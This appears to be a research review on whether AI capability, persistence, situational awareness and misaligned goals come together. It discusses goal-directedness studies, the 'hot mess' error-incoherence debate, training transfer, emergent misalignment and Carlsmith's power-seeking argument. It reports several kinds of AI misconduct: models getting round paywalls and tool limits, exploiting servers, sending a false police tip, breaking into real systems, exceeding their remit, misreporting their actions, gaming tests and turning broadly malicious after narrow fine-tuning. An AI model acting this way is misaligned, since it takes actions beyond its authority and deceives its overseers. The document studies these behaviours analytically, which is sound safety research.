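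Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Besides the tallest-tower task, the models had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. In a harder version, they also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. The last task also required measuring the blocks first.

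No model clearly used its full abilities on the tasks that involved measuring, though chance could explain the small shortfalls of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every model measured each block fewer times in the larger tasks. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times. It went ahead without doing so, and its towers were not the best it could have built.

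Models can become less accurate in long conversations, which might have explained these results. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one by one within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. With some exceptions among the Gemini models, the order also held in tests of how many measurements a model took before it stopped and whether it rebuilt a collapsed tower, both of which were meant to gauge persistence. Goal-directedness therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of a model, though instructions can shift it. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well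 short of what its abilities would allow.

Capability and consistent goal pursuit were only weakly linked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified set of towers when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models when building was part of a larger task. Persistence and intelligence are also weakly linked in people. But eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link, because the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The two models that came closest to using their abilities fully were also among the newest, which would fit such use increasing over time.

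The experiment also left out models that reason at length before acting, which have since become standard. Everitt and colleagues tried some, but the models often made up the environment's replies, so they could not be scored systematically. All the tasks took place in one simple simulated world. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing goal-directedness as a reliable measure would ideally take hundreds of tasks across dozens of fields.

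### A useless key and a faulty map

A model can also try hard but fail because it has misread its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in an agent running on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The agent received a complete text map of a grid with walls and moved one square at a time towards a goal. On 7 by 7 grids, 97% of its moves were the best available, compared with 79% on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task rather than to familiar layouts.

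The researchers then used probes to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal state. The map was blurred, but even on the largest grids it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's mistakes came from a faulty map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

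That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. A grid often has more than one best move, so some wrong moves would match a blurred map by coincidence. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. When the researchers altered the model's internal state in a single layer, its choice of move did not change, so they have not shown that the agent acts on the information the probes read.

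The agent also made mistakes that look more like distraction. It reached the goal every time when it had to fetch a key to open a locked door on the way. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Because they studied only one model, their results can't show whether more capable agents are less easily distracted. The results do show that an agent can perform poorly for at least three reasons: too little skill, too little effort or a mistaken belief about the situation.

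### Two ways of being wrong

An agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal should reach much the same wrong outcome each time. In a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that greater intelligence may make behaviour less consistent. He asked five scientists he knew to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six to rank them by coherence, meaning how well each one's behaviour fitted a single set of goals. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence.

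This was a survey of opinion, and the participants disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that people may simply find the goals of a cleverer creature harder to recognise. He later worked with Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, to replace opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

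error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have an average squared error of 4. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a related formula that works with probabilities.

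Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 for the model that always answers 12 and 1 for the model that alternates. Hägele and colleagues compare consistent failure to pursuing a wrong goal and inconsistent failure to an industrial accident.

Because error-incoherence is a share, it can rise while a model improves, as in this invented example.

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
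|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Newer model | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 60% |

The newer model has half as much error, but a larger share of it comes from inconsistency. Variance also rises slightly in this example, but error-incoherence can rise even when variance falls. If the newer model had a variance of 0.08 and a bias² of 0.12, both would be lower than in the older model, but error-incoherence would still have risen to 40%.

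### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about how an AI system should behave. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were less consistent in the longer attempts than in the shorter ones, though accuracy was about the same.

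This rise is not mathematically necessary. Suppose each step adds an independent random error with a variance of 1 and a constant error of 0.1 in the wrong direction. After n steps, the total error has a variance of n and a bias² of (0.1n)², or 0.01n². Variance makes up 91% of the error after 10 steps but only 9% after 1,000. A steady pull towards a wrong goal would therefore make failures more consistent as tasks got longer. Real errors rarely add up so neatly, but the models' failures became less consistent on longer tasks, which is some evidence that no such pull dominated their failures on these tasks.

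The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned which point to aim for faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

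In their blog post on the research, Hägele and colleagues note that bias and variance both fall as models grow. Larger models are therefore more consistent in the everyday sense, because they get more answers right and their answers vary less. But their failures are not reliably more consistent.

Combining several attempts also helps. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to a tenth but doesn't change the bias. This is easy with exam questions, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

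### Objections to the measure

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this measure. A nearly flawless model whose rare errors are random is almost totally incoherent, yet it could still pursue a harmful goal effectively. RobertM also argues that the "Hot Mess" paper emphasises the results that suit its theory. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell as models got larger on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

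Another objection is that the experiment with small networks measured capability rather than propensity. The smallest networks missed the target because they lacked the skill to follow the path, not because they had a different goal. The decline in bias in larger networks is therefore evidence of growing skill but little evidence about alignment. This objection seems right, because error-incoherence only separates consistent errors from inconsistent ones, and inability can cause either kind.

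In the comments on RobertM's post, members of the research team agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence", and their revised blog post describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. The researchers stood by their result on reasoning length and their claim that larger models do not reliably make more consistent errors.

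In the post, RobertM also complained that the paper more or less assumes models don't hide their aims. The researchers answered that a secret plan would show up as bias, because the model would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. RobertM separately told a commenter that such a model could appear friendly while anyone was measuring it. That argument has some force, since newer models are better at recognising tests. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, researchers can't tell from its errors in tests what it would do elsewhere.

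The same commenter defended the general approach, arguing that a highly capable system with a single wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. Scattered failures therefore count against the idea that models become capable before they acquire the right goals. The commenter thought this evidence was extremely weak but still worth collecting.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of reasoning length. A short argument might make only one or two of four answers look plausible, while a long one could make a case for any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question does not rule this out. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that at least three kinds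 of failure, with different causes and remedies, produce it.

When AI models work longer on tasks with a known right answer, their errors tend to become more scattered, and using larger models does not reliably change that. The measure cannot detect a goal that nobody has specified, because it defines bias as distance from a chosen target.

### An assigned task and a goal of one's own

Researchers set the goal in all the experiments with blocks, grids and exam questions. A model can be very persistent at an assigned task and have no aims beyond it, or it might put little effort into the task but favour the same outcome across many situations. Calling that outcome the model's own goal means only that the model tends to bring it about without instructions, even when this makes it do its task less well, and doesn't imply that the model has feelings about it.

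Anthropic calls it "agentic misalignment" when a model "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions". Anthropic's examples include protecting another model and steering a human coworker. In the company's earlier research, models took harmful actions, including blackmail, in invented scenarios, but it has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

Changing the task is one way to tell whether a model is acting to complete its assigned task or to pursue a separate goal. If an agent gets round a paywall to find figures for a report, it should leave the paywall alone when the report no longer needs those figures. If a model protects another model whether its job is to grade essays, schedule meetings or write code, the assigned task probably doesn't explain the behaviour. A single incident is seldom enough to tell, because it shows how the model behaves under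 only one task.

Training can also produce a goal that the user didn't assign but that comes from what the developers rewarded. If developers reward a model for code that passes tests, it may learn to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Hägele and colleagues worry that this kind of error could become the main kind in more capable models. As models get better at what training rewards, their other errors shrink, but the gap between what developers rewarded and what they wanted remains. Failures of this kind would become more consistent as models became more capable.

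Greater persistence at an assigned task isn't always an improvement. Suppose an agent has to collect 100 records, 20 of which are behind a fee it has no permission to pay or avoid. A random agent collects none, an agent that stops at the fee collects 80, and one that bypasses it collects 100. Goal-directedness is scored against the result an agent would get by fully using its abilities. If that result is 100, the obedient agent scores only 0.8, as if it hadn't tried hard enough. If only permitted actions count, that result is 80, so the obedient agent scores 1 and the other scores 1.25. Everitt and colleagues would normally take a score above 1 to mean that they had misjudged the agent's ability, but here it would mean that the agent had broken a rule. They also note that many ethical principles depend on agents not doing everything they can to reach a goal.

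### Workarounds on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government agencies' websites. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and the behaviour was much less severe than in the security incidents it reported in July and September.

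The workarounds for fees and link limits are good examples of persistence at a task, because in each case Claude found another way to get information after meeting an obstacle. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that Claude sought the information for a purpose of its own. But the company left out many details to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders can't check what the task was, how clearly the restriction was stated, or what Claude would have done with a different task.

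IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to send a police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields blank. This could be misplaced persistence in completing a form, or it could be an erratic mistake. Running the same task 30 times would help to distinguish these explanations by showing whether the model sends the tip every time or only once. Haiku is Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line of models, so this kind of overreach does not require the most capable ones.

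The July incidents were more serious. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 and an internal research model, among others, gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A model assigned to break into a practice target can do serious damage without any goal beyond that assignment if it can also reach real systems.

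Anthropic later reviewed transcripts of its own recent tests for similar behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, in tests using Anthropic's own isolation software, no model had broken through the barrier to reach outside resources that were off limits. But models had exploited mistakes in how staff had set up the barriers.

None of this shows whether more capable models do such things more often. A list of incidents leaves out how many times each model faced a similar restriction and stopped. More capable models also get longer tasks and more powerful tools, which give them more opportunities to overstep. To compare models, Anthropic would have to give them the same tasks, tools and restrictions and count how often each one broke the restrictions.

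### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to such a comparison. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September and made it because of safety concerns. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) adds that OpenAI had planned an October release and meant the model to carry out more complex tasks with less human help.

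*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within what it was authorised to do and one of reporting the actions it had taken. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the first problem as a greater tendency to exceed its remit in pursuit of a task.

Here a model built for harder and more independent work was also more likely to overreach, which is evidence against the assumption that each new model will be better behaved as well as more capable. The result fits the idea that persistence rises with capability, but one pair of models can't establish a trend. OpenAI may have changed the training in ways that encouraged overreach but had little to do with the model's abilities. An agent can also overreach because it has misunderstood the limits of its authority.

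The test results don't show that GPT-6.1 Astra had goals of its own. In Jackson's account, the model overreached while pursuing a task. Its false reports could also have served that pursuit, for example if training had rewarded work that only appeared complete. To find an independent goal, testers would have to see the model favour the same unassigned outcome across otherwise unrelated tasks.

Decisions like OpenAI's also affect what outsiders can learn by comparing released models. Suppose capability and overreach both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5 across all the models that developers train. If developers released only the half that overreached least, the correlation among the released models would be about 0.33. A study of public models could therefore find a weak link between capability and overreach partly because developers had not released the models that overreached most.

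## When training changes one trait, which others change with it?

When two traits rise together across finished models, the cause may be the models' size, their release dates or their developers' spending. Researchers can rule these out by training one model on one skill and measuring a different skill before and after. If mathematics and planning have a common cause and training on mathematics strengthens it, planning should improve too. If they rise together only because developers pay to improve both, planning should stay about the same.

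Such results can still mislead us about how skills are related. Training can raise a score on a second test just by teaching the model to answer in the required format, and it can lower one by overwriting something the model knew. A lack of transfer doesn't prove that two skills have nothing in common, because a model can get better at mathematics by learning tricks that are useless elsewhere.

### From mathematics to planning and code

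Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant. They gave one copy reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. They trained two other copies to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same problems (supervised fine-tuning). One trained on solutions with long reasoning and the other on short solutions.

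| Test (scores in %) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitating long solutions | Imitating short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| Agent planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Code | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

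The rise in planning may not be strong evidence of a common cause. In the last column, the copy that imitated short solutions improved by less than 5 points in mathematics but by almost 59 in planning, so better mathematical reasoning can't explain most of its improvement in planning. All three copies may simply have learned to answer questions in the expected form, which the original model did badly. The improvement in code is better evidence of transfer, because only reinforcement learning produced it.

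Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, avoided much of this problem by starting with a small model that could already reason and answer questions. They trained three copies with reinforcement learning, each on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code or knowledge-heavy subjects. No copy improved significantly overall outside its own field. The mathematics copy gained about 3 points in mathematics and lost about 2 elsewhere. It got better at code but worse at subjects such as law and medicine. With a different starting model, mathematics training added 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

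Even the link between mathematics and code is unreliable. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training improved puzzle-solving but often made models worse at code. Some skills also benefit more than others from training in other fields. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), such training improved mathematics, code and science, but did little for logic, simulation and work with tables. The researchers attribute this to pretraining text, which contains so much mathematics, code and science that almost any reinforcement learning helps models use what they already know.

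Two other results fit this explanation. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, although the models remained poor at the games. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning mainly restored abilities that earlier supervised training had damaged. In this kind of transfer, a model makes more use of abilities it already has, so several scores can rise together even if the underlying abilities are separate.

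Training can also improve reasoning while making another ability worse. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025), a model that handles images performed 7% worse on perception after researchers trained it only on reasoning rewards.

### From one agent task to another

Training a model on one agent task may help it only slightly on others, even though all agent tasks require it to act, observe the result and act again. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five simulated settings: a web shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a grid world. They trained models of two sizes in one setting at a time and tested them in all five. Across the ten training runs, the average gain was 46 points in the setting used for training and 3.4 points in the others. One model improved by 78.6 points at household tasks and by 4.9 elsewhere. Another got better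 at the grid world, but its shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses. Training a model on web shopping cut its success rate at household tasks from 25.8% to 10.8%. Training it on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, cut its success rate at shopping from 34.4% to 15.0%.

The two studies' results conflict for the same pair of tasks. In Xi and colleagues' smaller model, shopping practice raised the household score from 13.2 to 23.1. So how training one skill affects another also depends on the model and the training method. Liu and colleagues reduced the damage by adding irrelevant details to the training inputs. With this change, the model trained on Sokoban still succeeded at 24.8% of shopping tasks.

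Training on longer and more varied tasks may transfer better. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, trained an open model on 363 office tasks, such as reconciling spreadsheets and scheduling, none of which involved software engineering. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's success rate rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on office tasks it had not seen, and from 20.5% to 26.3% on a software engineering benchmark. The trained model solved 77 software tasks that the original had failed, but the totals imply that it also failed about 35 that the original had solved.

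The model's working habits changed too. It ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts at software tasks, up from 38%. The original model could run tests but usually didn't, so practice at office work seems to have changed a propensity in another field. But this was a single training run, and the model may have picked up the habit before reinforcement learning began, when it imitated 3,000 successful attempts by another model. Ritchie and colleagues did not test which part of the training caused the change.

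### When nobody can check the answer

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) found little sign that training models on mathematics also helps them with essays and advice, which have no single right answer. It should help if reasoning is one general ability. On chat and creative writing, models trained on mathematics scored 10 to 25 points below models of similar size trained on everyday requests. Another model scored the answers. The models differed in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of mathematics.

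Their controlled comparison shows that reasoning itself can help with open-ended tasks. They trained pairs of models in the same way, except that one model in each pair reasoned before answering. The reasoning models scored 3 to 7 points higher on chat tests. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a model trained directly on creative writing learned from comparisons between its own drafts. Human judges preferred its writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Models can therefore improve at tasks that are hard to check, but so far this has required training on such tasks.

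Most of these experiments trained small models on one kind of task at a time, while leading developers train much larger models on many kinds at once. Xi and colleagues found that training on a mixture of all five settings gave consistently strong results, so a model can become good at all of them without much transfer between skills. That fits Epoch AI's "contingent" world, in which developers build abilities separately, better than its "deep" world.

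### A narrow fault that spreads

Propensities can be more closely linked than abilities. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples.) The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code and argued for enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

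Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The second figure is a better guide to how far the problem spread, though neither set represents ordinary use. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

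In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Reinforcement learning produced the effect too. When they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, without showing it examples of bad behaviour, it became misaligned on unrelated questions. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

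Open models behave similarly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields.

The link has limits. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but it showed no broad misalignment. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model on both versions of the flawed code and did not reproduce the effect of presenting it as teaching material. The model gave misaligned answers 2 to 5% of the time after training on the ordinary version and 5 to 8% of the time after training on the teaching version.

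### The search for a shared internal feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what connects the bad behaviours. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, each active only for certain kinds of text. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning to see which features had become more active. The feature that most influenced misalignment was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

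They then strengthened the feature in the original model, which produced misaligned answers, and weakened it in the misaligned models, which suppressed them. This is much stronger evidence of a common cause than a correlation would be. But the feature doesn't control every kind of bad behavior. Strengthening the toxic persona made the model recommend more crimes but did not make it less accurate, while a feature related to sarcasm could cause factual errors.

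Nadaf looked for the common cause before any harmful training. He had an ordinary model process the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. The model's internal states differed in a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects. He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this pattern from its internal state. Removing it reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to the model without fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

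However, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad habit when Nadaf removed the pattern, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn the habit without the broader change. Nadaf also tested only one model.

A rival explanation is that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues for this explanation using a coding model. But Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning produced about as much emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as in one that had, so lost safety training can't be the whole cause. The fine-tuning method matters too. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a common, less compute-intensive method moved models towards the misaligned persona, while retraining the whole network moved them away from it.

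### How models could inherit character from text

A model may connect flawed code with a wish to rule the world because it learned from human writing. It can predict the next word better if it works out what kind of person is writing. A character who has lied and stolen in one chapter is more likely to betray a friend in the next. A model that learns such patterns will link the traits that writers link, so fine-tuning it to show one of those traits may bring out the others.

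Suppose that 5% of programmers are malicious, that a malicious programmer leaves a security flaw in 80% of programs, and that an honest one does so by mistake in 10%. One flawed program raises the probability that its writer is malicious from 5% to 30%, and a second raises it to 77%. But if a teacher has asked for flawed examples, honest and malicious programmers will both supply them, and the probability stays at 5%. Training could have a similar effect on a language model even if the model doesn't do this calculation. This would explain why presenting the code as teaching material made such a difference in the original experiment.

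If this is right, the bundling assumption is partly correct for the characters a model plays. Joe Carlsmith makes a related argument about motives in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* Models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from a vast amount of human text. He thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives, though a model can understand honesty without being honest. By contrast, evolution could not make people care about spreading their genes as such, because until recently people had no concept of genes.

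The evidence that these links come from human text is still indirect. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. But the documents came from a public collection that may differ from the models' training data. Fine-tuning on them did not reliably cause misalignment, even after the researchers turned them into answers to questions. Fine-tuning on answers that another model wrote on the same themes did cause misalignment, in up to 10% of cases. Perhaps the models could already imitate villainous characters, and these answers trained them to do so when responding as an assistant.

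Even if models inherit these links, they inherit them as writers present them. Fictional villains often announce their plans, but a real fraudster may be polite and pay taxes on time. Wang and colleagues describe the character their toxic persona feature produced as comically evil. A human correlation may be a poor guide to a model's character if writers exaggerate it or leave it out. Playing a character also can't give a model abilities it doesn't have, so a weak model playing a brilliant strategist still plans badly.

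### Heavier training and systems beyond people

Reinforcement learning could weaken these inherited links because it rewards results, whatever character would produce them. With enough training, a model could learn a combination of traits that is rare in human writing, such as being scrupulous with users and ruthless about passing tests. The model that learned to cheat on programming tasks is a possible example, since it became deceptive without becoming broadly malicious. But heavier training doesn't always weaken the links. Vetter and colleagues cite later studies in which reinforcement learning with faulty, or even seemingly harmless, rewards did produce emergent misalignment.

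Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith summarises part of their case as the claim that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange, inhuman drives. Emergent misalignment seems to count against this claim. If bad traits come together, good ones may too, so training a model to behave well in one area could improve its behaviour in others. Wang and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a misaligned model on a small amount of correct health advice. After 35 training steps, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned.

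The book's website responds in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, which accepts the finding as minor good news because it suggests that relatively weak AI systems may be more useful than expected. It gives two reasons why the correlation would not make a superintelligence safe. First, the model's internal direction for "goodness" may only roughly match what people value, for example by giving too much weight to social consensus, and a system that pursued it with enormous power could then do great harm. Second, a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. On this view, safety depends on the machinery that determines which character the model plays.

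The experiments give the second reason some support. If a few dozen training steps can remove a malicious character, a similar number might remove a good one. The traits are closely linked, but the character as a whole isn't firmly fixed. The first reason concerns systems far more capable than any that researchers have tested, so these results can't confirm or refute it. Human text also contains no record of real people with such abilities, so a correlation learned from ordinary people might not hold at that level of ability.

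Carlsmith finds it plausible that future systems will have strange motives, but doubts that this makes disaster inevitable. A system that reliably refuses to seize power could be safe enough to use even if its reasons for refusing are not human ones. He also objects to counting a model's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence about its motives while ignoring its good behaviour. If both count, emergent misalignment supports both sides, since it shows that training in either a narrow fault or a narrow correction can change a model's behaviour more widely.

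### Where the evidence is causal

| Link | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | Training on mathematics helps code in some studies and harms it in others | Causal |
| Mathematics and planning | Large gain in one model, perhaps mostly from learning how to answer | Causal, but unclear |
| One agent task and another | Small average gains, some large losses | Causal |
| Office work and software engineering | Moderate gain, with more checking | Causal, from one training run |
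| One harmful habit and others | Often spread together | Causal |
| Human text and linked character traits | Features match stories about villains | Correlational |
| General capability and recognising tests | Rise together across recent generations | Correlational |
| General capability and exceeding authority | Rose together in one unreleased model | Correlational |
| Reasoning and wider situational awareness | Not measured in these training experiments | None found |
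| Reasoning and goals of the model's own | Not measured in these training experiments | None found |

Nearly all the causal evidence links one ability with another, or one propensity with another. The bundling assumption also requires links between abilities and propensities, for which there is little evidence. Surge AI's model checked its work more often after training, but that is very different from having goals of its own.

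The closest evidence on situational awareness comes from two Olmo 3 models and OpenAI's o3, which showed more signs of recognising tests as their training progressed. But none of these cases isolates the effect of better reasoning. To isolate it, researchers could train one copy of a model on reasoning and another for just as long on something else, then give both the same tests of situational awareness and persistence.

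## Which accounts of AI danger need the traits to come together?

Training experiments have not shown that better reasoning gives a model goals of its own or a fuller understanding of its situation. How much this matters for safety depends on the threat model, a step-by-step account of how AI could cause serious harm. Some threat models require a single system that is highly capable of planning, understanding its situation and pursuing a goal. Others require only one strong ability, because people or other software do the rest.

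### An argument that names its traits

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) bases his case on three properties and defines each separately, so readers can easily see where the argument needs them together.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or military strategy, even if it is poor at everything else. Agentic planning means making plans from a model of the world and carrying them out to reach an objective. Carlsmith counts the Go program AlphaGo as an agentic planner, but excludes thermostats and programs that write a business plan on request but don't use it to pursue anything. A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world covers what it could gain from power over people and it uses this knowledge in its plans. Such a system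 could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

Agentic planning combines a capability, planning, with a propensity, goal-directedness. Strategic awareness overlaps with situational awareness but doesn't require a system to recognise when it is being tested.

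The argument has six premises, and each assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. Developers can build systems with all three properties at a reasonable cost.
2. They have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, worth more than a trillion dollars in total.
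5. This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

The three properties lead to harm because power helps with almost any objective. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes resources, information and better thinking as ways for an agent to increase its power to achieve its goals. A system without strategic awareness wouldn't notice that power would help it, and one without agentic planning wouldn't act on that. People could probably stop a system that had both but lacked advanced capability.

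Premise 1 requires only that developers can combine the properties, and premise 2 only that developers have reason to. None of this requires the properties to come together by nature. Nearly every car has both an engine and brakes because manufacturers put them there, even though the two have no natural tendency to occur together.

### Three reasons to expect the combination

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect systems with all three properties: the properties are useful, the available techniques may produce them, and they may arise by accident. He treats all of these as incentives in a broad sense. For example, if people pay well for tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants them to burn.

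He gives most weight to usefulness. Running a business or a series of experiments involves unfamiliar situations and few chances for trial and error. A system that can predict the results of its actions and choose between them should do better at such work, and one that advises on business or military strategy needs to understand power. Since 2021, developers have trained agents to carry out long tasks, which supports his argument about planning, and OpenAI intended GPT-6.1 Astra to do more complex work with less human help. The case for strategic awareness is weaker, because an agent can fix software or reconcile accounts without considering what it could do with power over people. But a developer who wants one system for every kind of office work, including strategy, can't easily leave out strategic awareness.

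According to the argument from available techniques, developers may find it cheaper to train one general planner with a broad picture of the world, and then adapt it, than to automate tasks one by one. Carlsmith adds that training on huge amounts of web text is a poor way to limit what a system knows about its own situation. That point has held up well, since two Olmo 3 models already had an internal signal separating tests from real use after pretraining. The evidence for a general planner is more mixed. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, training on one agent task helped only slightly with others. Training on a mixture of tasks worked well on all of them, so developers can build a general agent, but they have to choose tasks that cover the skills they want.

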